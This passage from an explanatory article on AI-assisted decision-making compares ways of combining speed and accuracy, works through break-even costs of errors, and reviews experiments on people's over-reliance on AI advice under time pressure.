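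The scores give different results because each weights accuracy against time differently. Suppose one group is 95% accurate in 10 seconds and another is 85% accurate. To tie under inverse efficiency and rate-correct, the second group would have to finish in 10 × 0.85/0.95, or 8.9 seconds, so saving 1.1 seconds offsets the ten-point drop in accuracy. Under the standardised scores, the saving has to be 2 seconds. Under the information transfer rate, the second group would have to finish in 10 × 0.390/0.714, or 5.5 seconds, a saving of 4.5 seconds. The highlights save 2 seconds, so they come out ahead under inverse efficiency and rate-correct, tie under the standardised scores and fall behind under the information transfer rate.

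The first weighting of errors against time comes from counting correct answers and treating an error as no worse than a blank. The third comes from counting information, since a label from someone who is right 95% of the time carries almost twice as many bits as one from someone who is right 85% of the time. In the standardised scores, the weighting depends on the spread of the data. If the standard deviation of times were 4 seconds instead of 2, balanced integration would favour the slower condition, and if it were 1 second, the faster one. The linear score has the same weakness. It would favour the faster condition by 9.0 to 10.3 if it used the standard deviation of single answers, 0.30, instead of 0.10. None of these weightings reflects how serious an error is in the job itself.

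The problem is clearer with random guessing. Someone who clicks without reading takes perhaps one second and is right half the time. Their inverse efficiency is 2 seconds and their rate-correct score is 0.5 per second, both far better than everyone else's. With the same averages and standard deviations as before, their linear score is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 seconds and their balanced integration score is −4 + 4 = 0, and both tie exactly with the careful readers' scores. Only the information transfer rate ranks the guesser last, with a score of zero.

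The drift-diffusion model offers a clearer comparison, and Liesefeld and Janczyk consider it "far superior in many ways" where it applies. It can be used to test whether people had worse evidence or only became less cautious. If people spent the whole 10 seconds weighing evidence, a person whose accuracy fell to 85% through lower caution alone would take only 4.6 seconds. Taking 8 seconds would then mean that the highlights had made the evidence worse. But if reading and clicking took up 6.3 seconds of every decision, lower caution alone would explain both the 8 seconds and the 85% accuracy. Distinguishing worse evidence from lower caution therefore requires an estimate of this non-decision time, in addition to average time and accuracy.

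### When one score is enough

When people become both faster and more accurate, as in the 2019 film-review study, all five scores improve and the choice of formula doesn't affect the ranking. The scores can give different rankings when either speed or accuracy improves and the other gets worse, which is also when a researcher most wants a single answer. Vandierendonck's 2018 paper concludes that a combined score doesn't seem appropriate in that situation. Liesefeld and Janczyk designed their score for such cases, but they meant it to recover differences in ability, not to decide whether the time saved justifies the errors.

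Researchers can use a single combined score as the main result if it measures the real aim of the task and they define it in advance. *The usefulness and precision of active manipulation of speed-accuracy trade-offs* (2024) proposes telling participants that they gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and have a limited time to collect as many points as possible. Participants are then trying to maximise the same total that researchers use as the score. In a workplace, the points would have to reflect how much time and errors actually matter there.

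Choosing the score in advance also prevents researchers from trying several and reporting the one with the most favorable result. Changing it later can be legitimate if they disclose the change. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (2021) reports that its researchers planned to use the rate-correct score, switched to balanced integration after learning of the rate-correct score's limitations, and published analysis code for each measure.

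Otherwise, a combined score should only supplement the separate results for time and accuracy. Some recent psychology papers do this. *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs* (2026) analyses accuracy and time separately before adding a balanced integration score, and *2D mental whiteboards* (2026) reports inverse efficiency alongside times and error rates.

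In studies of AI advice, an improvement on all five scores does not show that explanations help people. If people start out leaning towards the AI's answer, every score can improve while they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Whichever score researchers add, they still need to report time and accuracy side by side, separately for right and wrong advice.

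## When a loss of accuracy is worth the time saved

Suppose again that people label film reviews with 95% accuracy in 10 seconds each, and that highlights change this to 85% in 8 seconds. Every 100 reviews then take 200 seconds less and contain 10 more errors, so the shop saves 20 seconds for each added error. Whether it should accept this depends on how much harm a wrong label does, which nobody can work out from times and accuracy. Scores that combine time and accuracy still assume a rate of exchange between seconds and errors, and that rate would be the same if the labels were cancer diagnoses.

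### The break-even point

Let *A* be accuracy and *t* the seconds per decision. Let *b* be the value of a correct answer, *c* the damage from a wrong one and *w* the cost of one second of the person's time. Then

net value per decision = *bA* − *c*(1 − *A*) − *wt*

An added error costs *b* + *c*, because the shop loses a correct answer and also suffers the damage from a wrong one. If an explanation saves Δ*t* seconds per decision and lowers accuracy by Δ*A*, net value changes by *w*Δ*t* − (*b* + *c*)Δ*A*. The change therefore pays only when

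(*b* + *c*)/*w* < Δ*t*/Δ*A*

The left side is the cost of an added error in seconds of work. The right side is 2/0.10, or 20 seconds.

If the woman who labels the reviews costs the shop $18 an hour, 20 seconds of her time cost 10 cents. If the shop uses her labels only for a chart of how many customers liked each film, one wrong label among hundreds hardly changes the chart, so it probably costs the shop less than 10 cents and the highlights are worth using. But if the shop automatically sends a $5 voucher to every customer whose review is labeled "negative", wrongly labeling a review "negative" costs as much as 1,000 seconds of her work.

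The shop can't easily use the saved time to recover the lost accuracy. If three people used highlights to label each review and the majority decided, accuracy would be 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%, assuming independent errors. This would take 24 seconds of work per review and still be less accurate than one person working for 10 seconds without highlights.

If a doctor costs a hospital $180 an hour and a wrong diagnosis leads to $2,000 of further treatment on average, each wrong diagnosis costs as much as 40,000 seconds of the doctor's time, or about 11 hours. An explanation that added 10 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients would have to save more than an hour per patient to pay for itself. One that saved two seconds per patient could add no more than one wrong diagnosis per 20,000 patients without losing money. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*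 draws a similar contrast between software development, where a 19% slowdown costs money, and safety-critical work, where worse performance can cost lives.

These prices are rough, and people will disagree about what a patient's suffering is worth. But the hospital only needs to know whether an error costs more or less than the break-even amount, and for most diagnoses that is obvious.

### Missed cases and false alarms

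A single price per error is too simple when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose doctors check 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour, with two displays:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Time per scan | 30 s | 28 s |

Display B is faster and more accurate, but doctors miss twice as many tumours with it. If each false alarm adds 10 minutes of work, display B's 45 fewer false alarms save 45 × 600 = 27,000 seconds, and faster reading saves another 2,000. Display B also adds 10 missed tumours, so it is worth using only if missing a tumour is less bad than 2,900 seconds, or about 48 minutes, of extra work. Reading time, the only part a study of decision time would measure, is only 7% of the saving.

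Balanced accuracy would favour display A, by 90% to 87.5%. But it counts each missed tumour as nine false alarms because healthy scans are nine times as common as scans with tumours, regardless of how much harm a missed tumour does.

For example, before some genetic tests, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because the test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If they overestimate the percentage in a sample with too little tumour DNA, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimating the percentage in an adequate sample usually does less harm.

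In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. Their average error was significantly lower with the AI. But one common test depends on whether the sample contains more or less than 25% tumour cells, so moving an estimate across that threshold could affect a patient. The experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were wrong. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number.

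### When other cases are waiting

Saved time is worth more than the doctor's wages if other patients are waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one person deals with them, taking an exponentially distributed time over each. If *a* cases arrive per minute and each takes *s* minutes on average, then

average time from arrival to result = *s*/(1 − *as*)

Suppose a radiologist receives 10 X-rays an hour and spends five minutes on each. The average patient waits 5/(1 − 50/60) = 30 minutes for a result. If an explanation cuts the reading time to four and a half minutes, the wait falls to 4.5/(1 − 45/60) = 18 minutes. In a quieter department with four X-rays an hour, saving the same half-minute shortens the wait by only about one minute, from 7.5 to 6.4.

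Shorter waits can prevent harm. If one patient in 200 comes to serious harm for each hour of waiting, cutting the wait by 12 minutes prevents one such case per 1,000 patients. The busy department could then accept up to one additional, equally harmful misreading per 1,000 X-rays without increasing total harm. The quiet department could accept only about one per 11,000.

Errors can also lengthen the queue. If faster reading sent one X-ray in 10 back for a second look, the radiologist would read 11 an hour instead of 10. At 4.5 minutes each, they would take 49.5 minutes, almost the same as the 50 minutes the original 10 took.

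### Logic puzzles under time pressure

People in a hurry may use AI advice differently, so a trade-off between accuracy and time measured in an unhurried experiment may not apply in a busy department. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a version of the alien puzzles from Lage and colleagues. Participants played a doctor who had to treat as many sick aliens as possible, choosing one medicine for each alien from a list of its symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, the alien's brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. Vitamins were also acceptable but treated fewer symptoms.

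The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average of 0.70. With each recommendation it named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its explanation. Participants worked under one of four arrangements:

- no AI;
- "AI-before", with the recommendation and explanation on screen from the start;
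- "AI-after", in which people answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer;
- a random mixture of the other three.

Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the second timer turned red, but nothing else happened.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They did not rely significantly more on bad AI-before advice when timed. But after working with timers, they kept up their pace in the blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people 20 minutes either with timers or without. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

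| | Score, untimed | Time | Over-reliance | Score, timed | Time | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 s | – | 51% | 44 s | – |
| AI-before | 77% | 76 s | 41% | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| AI-after | 79% | 79 s | 36% | 76% | 55 s | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 76 s | 50% | 73% | 54 s | 44% |

Without timers, the three arrangements with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, AI-before was significantly faster than the other two, and people accepted significantly more bad recommendations.

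Timers lowered scores much more when people worked without AI. They saved 42 seconds per alien but lowered scores by 15 points, which is 280 seconds saved for each alien's worth of score lost. With AI-before, timers saved 35 seconds per alien and lowered scores by three points, or nearly 1,200 seconds saved for the same loss. The 280-second figure is uncertain because only about 20 people worked without AI in each condition.

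For people under time pressure, AI-before also looks better when patients would otherwise go untreated. At these average speeds, someone could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with AI-before and 22 with AI-after. They would score roughly 22 points with AI-before and 17 with AI-after. Mistakes would account for about two and a half more missed points with AI-before. AI-before is therefore preferable unless a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a correct prescription does good.

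Swaroop and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much they over-relied on the AI. When they split participants at the median, a person's group in the first 10 minutes predicted their group in the second 10. The half who over-relied more were faster but generally no more accurate than the AI, whereas the other half were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone. Part of that accuracy gap follows from the definition of over-reliance, because accepting bad recommendations lowers accuracy. But much the same pattern appeared in the second 10 minutes when they grouped people by their over-reliance in the first 10.

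On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers in the mixed arrangement scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after, though AI-after slowed them down. The other participants scored about as well either way and were faster with AI-before. This analysis was exploratory, and it covers only puzzles whose answers people could check from the rules on the screen.

### Giving people more time where it helps

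If extra time helps only some people, a designer could slow only them. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same puzzles in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Two wrong recommendations planted on easy puzzles were enough to classify people as over-reliers or not with 92% accuracy. In a second experiment with 526 people, some over-reliers saw no AI recommendation when the AI was uncertain. They scored three points above the AI's own average, while over-reliers who always had AI-before scored three points below it. The improvement took about 1.5 extra seconds per alien.

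Across all participants, however, the tailored assistance did not raise accuracy significantly or save time. People who did not over-rely on the AI took seven seconds longer with the version tailored to them than with AI-before. The test also favored tailored assistance, because the AI counted as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and a real system's confidence is much less reliable.

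In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic measure of confidence and varied the time by case. They were concerned about anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In their first experiment, 47 people saw an AI's predictions of whether school students would pass a class and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student to make their own. The researchers planted errors by reversing some of the AI's correct predictions. People disagreed with 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions, regardless of how long they had.

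Giving people 15 more seconds on each of 100 planted errors would thus take 1,500 seconds and catch 19 more of them, or 79 seconds per additional error caught. But if the AI is wrong on only one case in 10 and nobody knows which, spending the same 1,500 seconds across 100 cases would catch about two more errors, at nearly 800 seconds each. Limiting the extra time to cases where the AI is likely to be wrong would take far less time per additional error caught.

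Rastogi and colleagues prove that, within a fixed overall time budget, the best policy is to give people the longest time on cases where the AI's confidence is low and the shortest on the rest. The proof assumes that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. In their second experiment, half of the 40 students were low-confidence cases, so allowing 25 seconds for those and 10 for the others averaged 17.5 seconds.

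| | Average time allowed | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy, AI wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every student | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Long and short times at random | 17.5 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when AI confidence was low | 17.5 s | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence level shown | 17.5 s | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Reallocating the time had almost no effect by itself. It helped people catch mistakes the AI made with low confidence only when they could also see that its confidence was low, and the experiment can't show whether seeing this would have helped without the extra time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups with AI. People given more time without a reason also agreed less with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps because the long pauses made it seem unreliable.

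The column on the right also shows that people with no AI were right about these students 62% of the time, far more often than any group that saw the AI's wrong answer, including those who had the same 25 seconds.

### Time pressure before and after the advice

More time can make people more likely to follow an AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of time before the first answer depended on whether the task was spatial reasoning or estimating how many objects were present. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI.

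This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues' findings, but the participants in the two studies started from different positions. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, people saw the AI's prediction at once and needed a reason to reject it, which more time helped them find. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people already had their own answer and needed time to be persuaded to change it. Time pressure may keep people close to whichever answer came first. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but it would also fit the rise in over-reliance with AI-before.

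Specialists showed a similar effect in the pathology study, where the AI's estimate was visible from the start. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The AI led specialists to abandon a correct judgement about the 25% threshold in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with 19 cases in each group the difference could easily be chance.

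Taking longer can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer resisted more of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. Whether the extra time was worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and which error does more harm. Participants with more at stake tended to follow wrong advice more often, so a break-even calculation based on a low-stakes experiment may underestimate the errors people make at work.

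In longer tasks, using AI early can reduce the benefit of more time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the time, some throughout, some for the last third and some never.

| Essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
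|---|---|---|
| Chatbot first | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot last | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes instead of 30, people without a chatbot scored three points lower, while those who started with one scored only 0.7 points lower. A manager who saw only the 10-minute results would conclude that early access to the chatbot is best. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although the differences between the four groups were not significant.

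### Four possible results

A study that compares an explanation with advice alone can find that the explanation makes decisions faster or slower, and more or less accurate. If it improves one but worsens the other, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Results in which both improve or both worsen still need checking.

| Result | What it supports | Further check |
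|---|---|---|
| Faster and more accurate | A gain at any price, if all errors cost the same | Accuracy when the advice is wrong, and missed cases apart from false alarms |
| Faster but less accurate | A gain only if an added error costs less than the time saved per added error | Whether anyone uses the saved time, and whether errors create more work later |
| Slower but more accurate | A gain only if an avoided error costs more than the time spent per avoided error | How much longer other cases wait, and whether extra time on uncertain cases alone would do as well |
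| Slower and less accurate | A loss at any price, if all errors cost the same | Whether the most expensive kind of error became rarer |

### Setting the largest acceptable loss in advance

Many studies find that an explanation saves time with "no significant difference" in accuracy. This does not show that accuracy held steady, because data compatible with no fall in accuracy may be equally compatible with a large one.

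Suppose researchers collect 400 decisions with each of two displays, and people are right 90% of the time with the slower one and 89% with the faster one. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about five percentage points with the faster display to a gain of about three. The difference is far from significant, yet the faster display might cause five more errors per 100 decisions. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so accepting a faster display whenever the loss isn't significant rewards researchers for collecting too little data.

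Medical researchers avoid the problem with a non-inferiority test. Before the study begins, they set the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They conclude that the new treatment is acceptably close to the old one only if the whole confidence interval lies on the right side of that margin. For decision time, the margin follows from the break-even point:

largest acceptable loss of accuracy = seconds saved per decision / cost of an error in seconds

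If an explanation should save two seconds and each error adds 100 seconds of work, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, or margin, is 2/100, or two percentage points. The study with 400 decisions per display fails this test because its interval includes losses of up to five points. If both displays are in fact 90% accurate, researchers would need about 3,500 independent decisions with each to have an 80% chance of passing. They would need a separate margin for cases where the advice is wrong, and another for missed cases if those are especially serious.

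In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure scored 74% in 41 seconds with AI-before and 76% in 55 seconds with AI-after. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the three arrangements with AI (p = 0.45). *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes the accuracy levels as similar and suggests that giving recommendations first may be the better trade-off under time pressure. From the published standard errors, the interval for the accuracy difference runs roughly from a six-point loss with AI-before to a two-point gain. If an error added five minutes of work, saving 14 seconds would justify a loss of at most 14/300, or 4.7 points. The interval includes larger losses, so the experiment can't rule out an unacceptable one.

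The time saved is also uncertain. In the same experiment, it could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 21 seconds, and at 7 seconds the acceptable loss would shrink to 2.3 points. Researchers can allow for both uncertainties by adding a fixed penalty, in seconds, to the time of each wrong decision. With a penalty of 100 seconds, a correct answer after 8 seconds counts as 8 seconds and a wrong one as 108. They can then compare the average adjusted time for the two displays, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person. Anyone who considers errors more serious can repeat the calculation with a larger penalty.
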